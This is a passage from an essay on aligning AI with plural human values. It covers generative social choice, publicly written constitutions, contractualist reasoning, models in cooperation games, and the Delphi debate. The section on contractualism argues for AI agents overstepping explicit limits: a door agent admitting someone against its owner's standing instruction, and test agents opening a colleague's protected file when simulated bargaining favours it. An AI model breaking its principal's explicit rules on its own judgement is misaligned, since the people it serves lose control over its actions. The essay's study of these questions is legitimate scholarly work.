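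Suppose a slate of *k* statements is meant to represent *n* people. The method matches each statement to *n*/*k* people, so with 100 people and five statements, each statement is matched to 20 people. Each person *i* has a rating *u<sub>i</sub>*(*a*) for how well any possible statement *a* captures their view. The slate satisfies *balanced justified representation* if there is a matching such that, for every threshold θ, no group of at least *n*/*k* people would all rate some other statement at θ or higher but each rate their matched statement below θ. That other statement can be any possible statement, including one that nobody has written.

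In the loan example, suppose 20 of the 40 critics would all rate "He has stopped gambling and deserves another chance" 5 out of 6. A slate that matches all 20 to statements they rate 4 or lower is unfair to them. If opinions divide neatly, the slate will contain three statements defending the sister and two faulting her.

The method builds the slate one statement at a time. With blocks of 20, it picks the statement whose 20th-highest rating is greatest, matches it to the 20 people who rate it highest, removes those people and repeats the search among the rest. A short proof by contradiction shows that no group of 20 or more can all be treated unfairly. If such a group existed, all its members would still be present just before the method first removed one of them, so at least one available statement would have 20 ratings of θ or more. Because the method picks the statement with the greatest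 20th-highest rating, everyone removed at that step would have rated their match at θ or more. That includes a member of the group, which contradicts the assumption that all of them were treated unfairly.

The proof also shows the guarantee's limits. A group of 20 can satisfy it with one well-matched member, even if the other 19 are poorly matched. A group of 15 isn't entitled to one of five statements, however united it is. Whoever chooses the number of statements therefore decides how small a minority can be and still be entitled to one. With 25 statements, the four people who approve of locking the brother in a cellar would be entitled to a statement.

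Real models don't predict ratings perfectly. When GPT-4o predicted how people would rate statements about abortion on a scale from 0 to 6, its average error was 0.93, and when two ratings differed, it ordered them correctly 86.7% of the time. Fish and colleagues then collected 100 Americans' opinions on abortion policy and produced five statements. They recruited 100 more people and matched 20 to each statement. Of the new participants, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one gave a rating below "well". The result is striking for such a divisive subject, but the trial was small and covered only one topic.

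Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a sequel also titled *Generative Social Choice*, prove a weaker guarantee that still holds when the model makes errors and degrades gradually as the errors grow. They also limit the total length of the slate instead of the number of statements. If nine people hold one opinion and one holds the opposite, their rule gives the larger group nine-tenths of the space. This is a practical way to avoid false balance, but a majority with a poor argument would also get nine-tenths of the space.

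When *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* was published in 2025, generative social choice was the only method of this kind with a proven guarantee of representation. The Habermas Machine has no such guarantee, but it can produce a single text for the family to act on, which a slate can't provide. A slate suits a legislator who wants to know what the public thinks, or a model giving an Overton-pluralistic answer.

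### Turning public input into rules for a model

Developers have also used these methods to decide how a model should behave. In Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of principles called a constitution, and then trains on the results. Anthropic wrote the first constitution for its Claude models itself, but in *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked members of the public to write one.

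The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, though not necessarily by race. They excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements, and participants added 1,127 more. After the researchers removed duplicates and statements that were offensive, unclear or irrelevant, 275 remained. They considered "The AI should report illegal activity" irrelevant because changing the constitution would not give a model the ability to do it.

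Software sorted the participants into two groups according to how they voted. The researchers then scored each statement *s* by *group-aware consensus*, which multiplies the estimated chances that a random member of each group *g* agrees with it:

GAC(*s*) = Π<sub>*g*</sub> P(agree | *g*, *s*).

Suppose the groups make up 65% and 35% of the participants. If everyone in the first group and half of the second support a statement, it has 82.5% support overall but a score of only 0.50. A statement with 80% support in each group has slightly less support overall but a higher score, 0.64. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cut-off at about 0.72.

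*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The score protects the smaller of the two groups but does little for a minority spread across both, such as members of a small religion who make up 5% of each. The score also depends on how many groups the software finds. A statement with 90% support in every group would pass with two groups, where it scores 0.81, but fail with four, where it scores 0.66.

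Choosing consensus statements also removed some conflicts between values. According to Anthropic's 2023 announcement, participants were divided over one statement that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither entered the constitution. A model trained on it learns the principles people share, but gets no guidance on what to do when liberty and welfare conflict.

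Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The public model showed less social bias on a standard test, and the two did equally well on language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious subjects, the public model more often reframed the question positively where the Anthropic model refused. The researchers had no direct measure of how well either model followed its constitution. The study therefore shows that public input can produce a working model, but not how closely the model's behaviour matches what the public wanted.

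OpenAI has tried a more limited form of public input. In 2023 it funded ten teams to design ways for the public to take part. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, found that the projects shared several unspoken assumptions, and called for other kinds of participation that might start outside the technology industry. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave, and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out the behaviour it wants. Their views largely matched it. OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes, adopted some, and deferred or rejected others. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as one of the public feedback mechanisms the company is investing in. The survey participants acted as advisers, commenting on a document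 OpenAI had already written, and OpenAI decided which objections to accept.

### A constitution written by the company

Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, which did not come from a public vote, mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, with firm rules for a few high-stakes matters. When aims conflict, Claude should generally put safety first, meaning not undermining appropriate human oversight, and ethics second.

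Claude's constitution treats ethics as an unfinished inquiry and asks Claude to keep some confidence in several moral views instead of adopting one theory. On contested political and social questions, Claude should by default give balanced information and not volunteer its own opinion. When it has to act, it should try to act in ways that people with very different values could reasonably accept. The constitution says this need not mean being bland or pleasing everyone, and it recommends aids such as the golden rule.

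People voted for each principle in the public's constitution, but it contains little about the questions that divided them. The company's constitution covers disagreement much more fully, though nobody outside the company voted on it. The user who asks about the loan also has to trust the model's own estimate of what others could accept, which nobody checks with those people.

### Reasoning about what people would agree to

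In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) develop the idea of acceptable action into a method. *Contractualism* holds that people with different values can work out what to do by asking what they would agree to under ideal bargaining conditions. No one has unlimited time or information, so Levine and colleagues propose that an AI system should use approximations that need less of both and choose among them according to the stakes, much as people seem to do.

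They describe the ideal agreement with a formula from the mathematician John Nash. If Δ*u<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) is what person *i* gains from arrangement *x*, compared with having no agreement, the best arrangement is the one with the highest product of gains,

Π<sub>*i*</sub> Δ*u<sub>i</sub>*(*x*),

among those that leave everyone better off. The system doesn't search for this arrangement directly. It chooses a method *m* that leads to some arrangement *x<sub>m</sub>*, and tries to maximise the expected value of

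Π<sub>*i*</sub> Δ*u<sub>i</sub>*(*x<sub>m</sub>*) − *C*(*m*, *x<sub>m</sub>*),

where *C* is the cost of using the method, including computation and the effort of asking people.

Suppose the sister is on a long flight when a pipe bursts in her flat. Her brother, who lives downstairs, asks the AI agent that controls her door to let him in so he can turn off the water. She has told the agent never to let anyone in without her permission.

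The easiest option is to apply the rule. She hasn't given permission, so the agent keeps the door locked and her flat floods. The rule is sensible on ordinary days, but she made it without thinking of burst pipes.

The other approach is to simulate the bargain the two would strike if the agent could reach her. This requires estimating what each would gain compared with leaving the door locked.

| Arrangement | Sister's gain | Brother's gain | Product |
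|---|---|---|---|
| Let the brother in | 8 | 6 | 48 |
| Let the building's caretaker in | 7 | 5 | 35 |

The agent should let the brother in. But suppose it also knows that he once took her jewellery to pay for gambling, and the risk of this happening again lowers her expected gain from the first arrangement to −2. She would no longer agree to it, so the agent should call the caretaker. Bargaining takes more work than applying the rule, and the quality of the answer depends on how well the agent knows the people involved.

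*Universalisation* lies between these two routes and involves considering what would happen if everyone followed a policy. For example, if everyone opened their doors to anyone who reported a leak, burglars would falsely report leaks to get in. A policy of admitting only the caretaker would pass this test, and the agent could store it as a rule for next time. The agent could also ask the people affected to bargain in person, which takes the most effort but is closest to the ideal.

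An advantage of using the product is that we can choose between arrangements without a common scale for different people's gains. If we multiply all the sister's gains by ten, every product grows tenfold and the order stays the same. But a scale is still needed to decide how hard the system should think. The system subtracts a penalty for thinking, so a tenfold product makes methods that require more thinking look more worthwhile.

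The starting point, meaning what happens without an agreement, matters even more. If the sister has already locked her brother in the cellar and he stays there unless they agree, a promise to repay in return for his freedom leaves both better off. Levine and colleagues are surely right to exclude agreements that involve coercion, deception or manipulation, but the system must then recognise coercion before it starts bargaining, and people can disagree about what counts as coercion.

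### Do models know when to break a rule?

In an early test of this ability, *When to Make Exceptions* (2022), Jin and colleagues asked models about cases that might justify breaking a familiar rule, such as not cutting in line or not damaging someone else's property. Their prompt led the model through questions about the purpose of the rule and who would be better or worse off if someone broke it. This method predicted people's verdicts better than seven existing models did, by 6.2 points on the F1 measure of accuracy. The models are now very old, but the design is still useful because it scores models against people's own judgements.

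Levine and colleagues wrote 240 cases about AI agents and supplied the answers themselves. In one case, an agent must decide whether to open a protected file belonging to a colleague who can't be reached. In the 120 easy cases, following the rule and bargaining lead to the same answer. In the 120 hard cases, everyone benefits if the agent breaks the rule. The researchers tested four models on the cases under different instructions.

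| Instruction | Easy cases | Hard cases | Text the model wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply the rules | Nearly perfect | Low accuracy | Little |
| Simulate a bargain | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect | Most |
| Choose a method first, then use it | Nearly perfect | High accuracy | In between |

In the hard cases, the researchers defined the correct answer as the one that bargaining would give, which makes bargaining's high accuracy there less impressive. The experiment doesn't show that people would accept these exceptions. It is more informative that models told to choose a method tended to use the longer reasoning only when a case needed it. The models were already reasonably accurate with only a short instruction to give a verdict, and the smallest, o4-mini, gained most from the extra guidance.

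This approach could help with steerable pluralism by suggesting where steering should stop. An agent could follow its user's values up to the point where the other people affected would not accept the result. But contractualism may not be neutral between values. Someone who thinks a promise binds even when everyone would gain from breaking it will reject the method itself, along with some of its answers.

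### Models in cooperation games

Economists use public-goods games to study cooperation. Suppose four players have 100 points each and can keep them or put them in a shared pot, which the organiser doubles and divides equally. If everyone contributes, each player ends up with 200 points. But each contribution of 100 returns only 50 to the player who made it, so a selfish player keeps the points and hopes the others contribute.

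In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), Li and Shirado found that GPT-4o contributed in 96% of such games, while the reasoning model o1 contributed in only 20%. Across several games, models that reason before answering were generally less willing to cooperate or to punish those who didn't, and groups with more of them earned less in repeated play. This suggests that more reasoning won't automatically lead a model to the agreements contractualists have in mind. But the models may have treated the game as a puzzle with a textbook answer, so reasoning may not make them selfish in ordinary conversations.

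Pires and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models how to judge people described as helping or refusing to help someone. The models largely agreed when the person in need had a good reputation. When that person had a bad reputation, the judgements varied between models and between cases. The sister's refusal is a case of the second kind, since her brother gambled away the last loan. In simulated populations that adopted the models' judgements, these differences greatly affected how common cooperation became.

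Training can make a model more cooperative. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi trained a small model to play the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray. One version lost points for betraying a partner who had just cooperated, and another earned points based on the two players' combined score. The training could undo a selfish strategy the model had learned earlier, and some of what it learned carried over to other games. However, each reward is based on a single moral theory, the first on duty and the second on total welfare, so even learning one perfectly would make a model more moral only by that theory's standard, without making it more pluralistic.

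Groups of models can also develop shared norms without anyone choosing them. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) repeatedly paired models that earned points for picking the same name from a list. The whole population settled on one name, and sometimes it systematically favored a name that individual models had not preferred on their own. A small group that always used a different name could eventually change the convention. The experiment tested names and not moral rules, but it shows how agreement among AI representatives could come from their interactions and have little to do with the people they represent.

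A model that cooperates better may therefore reflect plural values less accurately. In public-goods games, some people contribute regardless of what others do, many contribute only if others do, and some keep everything. A model that matched this distribution would sometimes let its partners down, while one that always contributed would be a better partner but would represent the population less accurately. Similarly, a mediator could bring the family to agreement with a statement that omits the aunt's belief that a promise to a brother is never cancelled, and she might endorse it to keep the peace. Counting endorsements would record this as a success, so researchers should also ask each person whether the statement still contains their original view.

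## Whether a pooled judgement is a value

If all five members of the family endorse paying the brother's rent, they have settled a question that was theirs to decide. A model that tells strangers whether a refusal was acceptable is in a different position, even if it bases its answer on a careful count of human judgements. A woman who wants to know whether she acted rightly could still ask why that count should matter to her. People argued publicly about this question in 2021 over Delphi, a system that researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington trained to predict moral judgements of everyday situations.

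### What went into Delphi

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) describe their training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, which they compiled from five existing datasets.

| Source | Examples | Where the verdict comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry 101 | 1,449,134 | The judgement inside a rule that a worker wrote |
| Moral Stories | 144,000 | Workers wrote one moral and one immoral action for each story |
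| Scruples | 28,296 | Workers chose the worse of two actions |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 28,242 | Workers marked social media posts as offensive or not |
| ETHICS, short everyday scenarios | 20,948 | Labels on which workers largely agreed |

Social Chemistry 101 has only 292,000 rules, so each one became about five examples. A program could turn "It's okay to refuse a loan to a gambler" into a statement to accept, a reversed statement to reject, the action on its own, and the action phrased as a question. The total of about 1.7 million therefore counts training examples, which come from far fewer human judgements.

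The team started with a version of T5, an 11-billion-parameter Google language model, that other researchers had already trained on commonsense questions. They trained it on the Norm Bank for about three days. The resulting model outputs a class (good, discretionary or bad) and a phrase, such as "it's rude" for "ignoring a phone call from my friend". If the user adds "with whom I just had a fight", the phrase becomes "it's ok".

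Delphi's headline accuracy is 92.8%, the share of sampled answers that a majority of three online workers judged plausible. The general-purpose model GPT-3 scored 60.2%, or 82.8% with 30 worked examples in its prompt. In the 2025 version of the work, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*), Jiang, Hwang and colleagues also report a score of 79.5% for GPT-4.

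The plausibility test is lenient, because someone can find "it's okay" a plausible answer about the loan and still disagree with it. When Delphi had to match the recorded class, it did so 80.4% of the time. That rises to 93.5% if "good" and "discretionary" count as the same answer, but praising the sister for refusing is different from saying the choice was up to her.

### The answers that drew criticism

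Delphi went online on 14 October 2021. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır, 2022) reports that people began posting its flawed answers on social media almost immediately. Delphi's developers changed the website to stress that it was a research demonstration, and updated the software to stop it giving racist and sexist verdicts. Within a year, the public had sent it more than four million queries.

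Jiang and colleagues report some of the failures themselves. In their model's outputs, "performing genocide" was "wrong", but doing so "if it creates jobs" was "okay". Torturing a cat was "okay" if others didn't see it. Practising the drums was "okay" at 12:15 and "rude" at 12:30.

Only some of these failures count against pooling. The crowd workers presumably never approved of genocide for the sake of jobs. The team attributes that kind of error to harmless phrases that usually accompany good actions and can flip a verdict, so the fault lies in how the model generalises. But Delphi also called it "normal" to eat with the left hand in India, where many people consider it unclean. Most of the workers whose backgrounds are known were white Americans, and a model that predicted their judgements perfectly might well make the same mistake.

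The team also combined 38 human rights with 213 kinds of people, in sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi gave the wrong answer to 1.3% of the sentences, and to 6.1% of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When the team changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall error rate fell to 0.2%. The first wording can be read as a report on how the world treats poor people, so some of the errors may be accurate descriptions of injustice. A model trained on a mixture of descriptions and verdicts cannot reliably detect which one the user wants.

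### The case against a model of average morality

*A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) responded directly to Delphi. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) extended the argument to any model that outputs moral verdicts learned from a crowd.

Critics of Delphi, a model trained to predict people's moral judgements, argue that averaging those judgements reproduces the status quo. Hostility to Roma people is a majority view in some parts of Europe, and a model trained on judgements collected there could inherit it. Moral views also change, often because a minority objects for a long time. If Delphi had been trained in a slave-owning society, it would probably have judged slavery acceptable, and it would have scored very well on accuracy because its answers would have matched the prevailing view.

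Talat and colleagues also argue that any system that outputs moral judgements is normative, whatever its makers intend, because a moral judgement ranks some ways of acting above others. A pollster who reports that 60% of people accept the sister's refusal is describing people's views, whereas Delphi's "it's okay" is a judgement of what she did. Talat and colleagues add that conflicting judgements are useful in a description of a population but become contradictions in a guide to conduct.

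Finally, nobody answers for the verdict, so anyone who thinks it is wrong has nobody to argue with. The workers could have defended their own judgements, but they have no control over what the model does with them and will never hear about the sister. The model can't be held accountable, and its makers say that it only reflects other people's views. Talat and colleagues call this "populism without democracy", because it appeals to the majority without letting anyone debate.

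Contrary to the 2021 critique, the majority vote of three workers scored Delphi's answers and did not set its training labels. Most of those labels each record one worker's judgement, taken from a rule that worker wrote. The averaging happens in training, when the model fits many people's verdicts on similar cases, and in use, when it outputs one answer. The objection about the status quo applies equally to this averaging.

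### The reply

In a 2022 revision of their paper, Jiang and colleagues compare Delphi with the World Values Survey, which publishes dominant moral opinions without endorsing them. They say that treating such opinions as binding would need further arguments, which they don't offer. They also argue that conflicting inputs aren't a problem in principle, since moral philosophers routinely start from conflicting intuitions and work towards consistent principles.

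The second point is right, but it justifies a process that Delphi doesn't carry out, as the team acknowledges. The comparison with a survey is even weaker, because Delphi answers with a single phrase that doesn't show how many people gave each answer.

Delphi's probabilities don't seem to contain the percentages either. In *Apolitical Intelligence?*, Rystrøm (2023) compared Delphi's answers on American social issues with those of visitors to ISideWith, a website that matches people with political parties. Rystrøm measured controversy on a yes-or-no question as four times the product of the shares answering yes and no, which is 0.96 for a 60–40 split and 0.19 for a 95–5 split. Delphi was mostly confident about everything, and its certainty had no relationship to controversy. If it were a good record of opinion, it should have been less certain on the more controversial questions.

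On a scale from 0 to 1, Delphi's answers were also 0.11 closer to Democrats' answers than to those of all respondents, and 0.14 further from Republicans' answers. The website's visitors aren't a representative sample, and policy questions are outside Delphi's intended range. Even so, these results give little support for calling Delphi a description of American morality. Fraser and colleagues found a similar lean when they adapted moral questionnaires for Delphi. Its answers gave the most weight to care and fairness and the least to loyalty, which resembles the views of younger and more liberal Americans.

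In 1951 John Rawls proposed a "decision procedure for ethics", in which a philosopher would collect people's judgements on many cases and look for principles that explain them. In their 2025 article, Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as an application of this idea on a scale that Rawls could not have attempted. They argue that starting from examples leaves less room for the researchers' own values than starting from rules would.

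Rawls's 1951 paper admitted only the considered judgements of competent judges, not everyone's first reactions. These judges were informed, fair-minded people who had looked into the case and did not stand to gain from the verdict. Rawls also wanted explicit principles that others could inspect, whereas Delphi has 11 billion numerical parameters.

Rawls later argued that principles should also be able to overrule judgements, and that we should revise both until they fit. He called this method reflective equilibrium. Jiang and colleagues accept that Delphi covers only half of it. They also concede that Delphi has pervasive biases and limited knowledge of other cultures, and that its annotators were a narrow group of mostly educated white Americans. They agree that it isn't fit to be an authority on how anyone should act.

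One of the two remedies the researchers tested was Delphi+, for which workers corrected answers to 78,131 queries from the public demonstration, many of them about race, gender and other identities. This cut the error rate on the human rights test from 1.3% to 0.7%. The researchers chose the topics, but the corrections still came from a crowd.

The other remedy, Delphi-Hybrid, adds rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". For each query, the system collects Delphi's verdicts on the whole sentence, its parts and its paraphrases, along with verdicts from the rules. It then decides which to keep. Let *x<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if it keeps verdict *i* and 0 if it drops it, and let *x<sub>ij</sub>* be 0 if it keeps both verdicts in a contradictory pair and 1 otherwise. The system maximises

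Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *w<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>* + Σ<sub>*ij*</sub> *x<sub>ij</sub>*,

where *w<sub>i</sub>* is 3 for verdicts on the whole sentence and its paraphrases and 1 for the rest. Suppose "okay" for the sentence about genocide and jobs contradicts four other verdicts, which all condemn it. Keeping all five scores 3 + 4 = 7. Dropping "okay" scores 4 for the remaining verdicts and 4 for the resolved contradictions, or 8. The system drops it and answers that the act is wrong.

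Accuracy rose by 3.7% on difficult queries and fell by 2.0% on the Norm Bank. Users can also see which rule made the difference, an improvement on Delphi. However, the team chose the weights by trial on development data. The rules were also supposed to correct the crowd's judgements, but the team judged their success on the difficult queries by the majority verdict of five workers.

### From what people judge to what is right

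Neither side in this dispute thinks that a majority verdict is right just because it is the majority's. People's judgements might still be connected with what is right, because their agreement could make an act right, be evidence that it is right, or give a decision authority even if it is mistaken.

The idea that agreement makes an act right is the hardest to defend. It implies that abolitionists were wrong about slavery until they persuaded enough people, and then became right even though slavery itself hadn't changed. Even a relativist needn't accept this, because a society's deepest principles may condemn something that most of its members tolerate.

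Treating agreement as evidence is more promising, but how good the evidence is depends on how people came to their judgements.

Some people judge without reflection or information. A worker who labels one-line descriptions all afternoon has no way to find out whether the brother still gambles. Talat and colleagues cite an experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper, so even the medium may matter. This is a good objection to hasty polls but not to pooling itself, because researchers can supply the missing facts, allow time for discussion and ask again. If the 60–40 split becomes 85–15 once everyone knows that the brother was at the casino last night, the original split was mostly due to missing information.

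The workers also had nothing at stake. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that people who suffer a harm tend to know more about its effects, which is a reason to give their judgements more weight. But the brother has the most at stake in the loan, and nobody would let him decide the matter alone. Rawls likewise excluded judges who stood to gain. Whether a stake makes someone a better judge depends on whether ignorance or self-interest is the greater danger in that case.

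Judgements can also adapt to injustice. Imagine a town where families raise girls to believe that their earnings belong to their brothers. Ninety of 100 people there fault the sister, including most of the women. A larger sample would not correct this, and neither would asking the people most affected, because they have learned to accept the arrangement. I think this is the most serious of these objections for anyone who hopes to correct pooled judgements by pooling more of them.

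The charge of adaptation is also easy to abuse, since anyone can dismiss an unwelcome opinion as the product of upbringing. A fair critic needs some independent sign of adaptation, for example that women who have lived elsewhere judge differently, or that those who disagree are punished for saying so. Such signs show that the women who made the judgement would probably have made it whether or not it was true. That makes the judgement weak evidence, but doesn't prove it false.

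A shared verdict can hide incompatible reasons, as with the two friends who both defended the refusal. That does no harm if people only need to agree on this case. But a value applies across many cases, and a count of verdicts doesn't show which reason to apply to the next one. So a pooled verdict isn't, strictly speaking, a value. (Pooling the reasons separately can produce a contradiction, as the discursive dilemma shows.) Delphi did learn something more general than single verdicts, because it condemned killing a bear to please a child but allowed killing a bear to save a child. However, it learned a composite of many people's reasons, and that combination may not be one that anybody holds.

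Finally, a sample can leave people out. If the survey had missed the 20 people from households that share everything, only two of whom side with the sister, support for her would have been 58 out of 80, or 73% instead of 60%. Better recruitment can fix this, but it can't add people who are not yet born, young children or animals, and some moral questions are mostly about them. Someone else has to speak for them, and sampling can't determine who that should be.

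### When errors cancel

The best argument for treating pooled judgements as evidence is based on cases where averaging many guesses gives an accurate estimate. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported on a competition at a country fair to guess the weight of an ox. Individual guesses varied widely, but the average was very close. Jiang and colleagues use the similar example of marbles in a jar. They suggest that if there are objective moral truths, averaging many judgements might approach them in the same way, though they don't commit themselves to this.

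The Marquis de Condorcet had proved a version of this for votes in 1785. His jury theorem makes several assumptions:

- There are two options, and one of them is correct.
- Each voter picks the correct one with the same probability *p*, which is greater than ½.
- The voters' errors are independent.
- Everyone votes for the option they believe to be correct.

For an odd number *n* of voters, the probability that the majority is right is then

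Σ<sub>*k*=(*n*+1)/2</sub><sup>*n*</sup> C(*n*, *k*) *p<sup>k</sup>*(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−*k*</sup>,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of *n*. This rises towards 1 as the group grows. If *p* is below ½, it falls towards 0.

| Number of voters | Majority is right if *p* = 0.6 | Majority is right if *p* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

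Under the theorem, the same vote on the loan can strongly support either verdict, depending on how likely each voter is to be right. Suppose the two verdicts were equally likely to be correct before anyone voted. If each of the 100 people had a 0.6 chance of being right, a lead of 20 votes for the sister makes the odds in her favour 1.5<sup>20</sup> to 1, or about 3,300 to 1. If each had a 0.4 chance, the same lead makes the odds about 3,300 to 1 against her. The poll can't show which chance is the true one, because either could produce a large majority.

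Anyone can check guesses of the ox's weight against a scale, but there is no comparable way to check people's moral reliability. The example of the town that takes its daughters' wages shows how *p* could fall below ½ for a whole population.

Independence is doubtful too, because people share newspapers, religions and schools. Suppose there is a 30% chance that some common assumption misleads everyone, and that otherwise each person is right 86% of the time. Each person is still right about 60% of the time overall, but the majority is now right only about 70% of the time, whether there are 101 voters or a million. Using templates to copy judgements into a Norm Bank adds no independent voters.

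The assumption that there is one correct answer is the most disputed. Talat and colleagues call it a category error to treat morality like the weight of an ox, because an ox's weight has a single answer that people can verify. That claim is stronger than they need. Some philosophers hold that moral questions do have correct answers, and the fact that nobody can look those answers up doesn't refute them. But the comparison does show that even if there is a correct answer, nobody can use it to test whether the crowd is reliable. A value pluralist may add that sometimes neither option is better, so there is no correct answer around which people's errors could cancel out.

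The theorem is much more useful for the factual parts of a moral disagreement. Five relatives who have each seen the brother on different evenings will probably judge better together than separately whether he has stopped gambling. If that was what they disagreed about, pooling their observations may settle the moral question too.

### When a fair procedure is enough

People often accept the result of a vote even when they think it is wrong. They do so because they need a common rule and had a fair chance to influence it, and the other side would have had to accept defeat too. On this view, a pooled judgement can have authority without being true. The same thought led Gabriel to look for fair ways of choosing principles for AI.

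A vote has authority because voters know that they are voting and what the result will be used for, and because they can argue beforehand, campaign to reverse the decision and remove whoever carried it out. The making of the Norm Bank lacked these features. The workers behind Social Chemistry 101 were writing rules of thumb for a research dataset. They had not agreed to govern anyone, and the people who later consulted Delphi had not chosen them as representatives.

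A vote also has authority only over matters that need a common decision. A city needs a common speed limit, but it doesn't need an official view of whether the sister was right to refuse, and most people would resent a referendum on that question. Everyone who uses an assistant does share its defaults, however, including whether it gives verdicts on family disputes. A fair procedure could legitimately settle how the assistant should respond to the sister, but it would leave open whether she acted well.

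### Collecting values instead of verdicts

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman propose replacing verdicts with people's answers about what they pay attention to when they choose, and then asking which of these values are wiser. The result is a *moral graph*, in which each entry records that people consider one "values card" wiser than another in a particular context.

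For the loan, the context might be "a relative who gambles asks for money". One card describes attending to whether the family stays close, and another to what would help the relative support himself. Participants consider a person who used to live by the first card and now lives by the second, and judge whether that person has become wiser. If most of them think so, the graph gets an arrow from the first card to the second.

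This differs from counting supporters, because a value that starts with minority support can win if others come to see it as an improvement. Suppose 60 people start with the card about closeness and 40 with the card about independence. If most of the 60 come to see the independence card as a deeper version of what they already wanted, that card wins. The graph also records the reasons, so a model could apply them to a case that nobody had voted on.

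The team tried the method with 500 Americans on three divisive topics, including advice about abortion. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and a similar share thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value had not come out as the wisest. These results are encouraging for such divisive topics, but they measure satisfaction with the process and can't show that the values at the top are wiser.

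The method still has to combine participants' judgements about wisdom, so it keeps the difficulties of pooling. Majority judgements could form a cycle, which would leave no wisest card. In the town where sisters hand over their wages, most people might sincerely regard giving up one's own claims as a gain in wisdom. The method deals best with hidden reasons and unreflective answers, and hardly at all with adapted judgements.

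### Standards for a role

Tan and colleagues go further and reject pooled preferences as the target for AI. They first set out the main theoretical argument for pooling, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose every person, and the AI system too, has preferences consistent enough to represent with a utility function, and that they all share the same beliefs about the facts. Suppose also that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everyone does. Then the system's utility for an outcome *x* must be a weighted sum of people's utilities:

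*U*(*x*) = *w*<sub>1</sub>*U*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) + *w*<sub>2</sub>*U*<sub>2</sub>(*x*) + … + *w<sub>n</sub>U<sub>n</sub>*(*x*).

The theorem doesn't supply the weights. Suppose refusing is worth 10 to the sister and 0 to her brother, while lending is worth 2 to her and 9 to him. With equal weights of 0.5, lending wins by 5.5 to 5. With 0.6 for her and 0.4 for him, refusing wins by 6 to 4.8. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, but that requires a common scale for different people's utilities. Tan and colleagues doubt that such a scale is generally available, or that one person's values always fit on a single scale.

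They also distinguish several things that developers lump together as preferences. Someone may enjoy stories that a model copies from a living author and still think the copying is wrong. A survey about enjoyment would find a majority in favour, but that result shouldn't be read as a moral judgement. They suggest that authors might have a veto on copyright questions, and that developers might give more weight to the people targeted by harmful language. Whatever rule developers use, its output is information about what people care about and shouldn't be treated as the standard of what is right.

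Instead of preferences, they propose norms that suit the system's role and that the people affected would negotiate. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general assistant should act as an ideal assistant would, admitting when it is unsure what the user wants, leaving hard choices to the user and refusing to help harm others. Such an assistant could help the sister see what matters to her and tell her what her brother might say, without saying whether she was right.

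Their paper is an argument and a research agenda, and it doesn't test whether people could agree on such norms or whether a model would follow them. It suggests existing methods such as constitutional training and moral graphs as first steps. On this view, even RLHF raters who mark replies as harmless or helpful are already applying a standard rather than reporting what they want for themselves.

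Using role norms avoids asking a crowd whether the sister acted rightly, but judgements are still pooled when the norms are negotiated. Somebody must decide who counts as affected, how much weight each party's objection gets and what happens if talks fail. Tan and colleagues favour contractualist methods partly because self-interested companies and governments could accept them but have little reason to build a system that serves everyone impartially. However, a bargain tends to favour parties who can walk away without serious loss, and the workers who label data usually can't.

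Still, pooling judgements makes more sense here than in Delphi. A norm for assistants is a shared rule, so a fair procedure can give it some authority, and people can read it and campaign to change it. A named company also has to apply it, so if the assistant tells the sister that she was wrong when its published role was to help her think, she at least knows whom to complain to.
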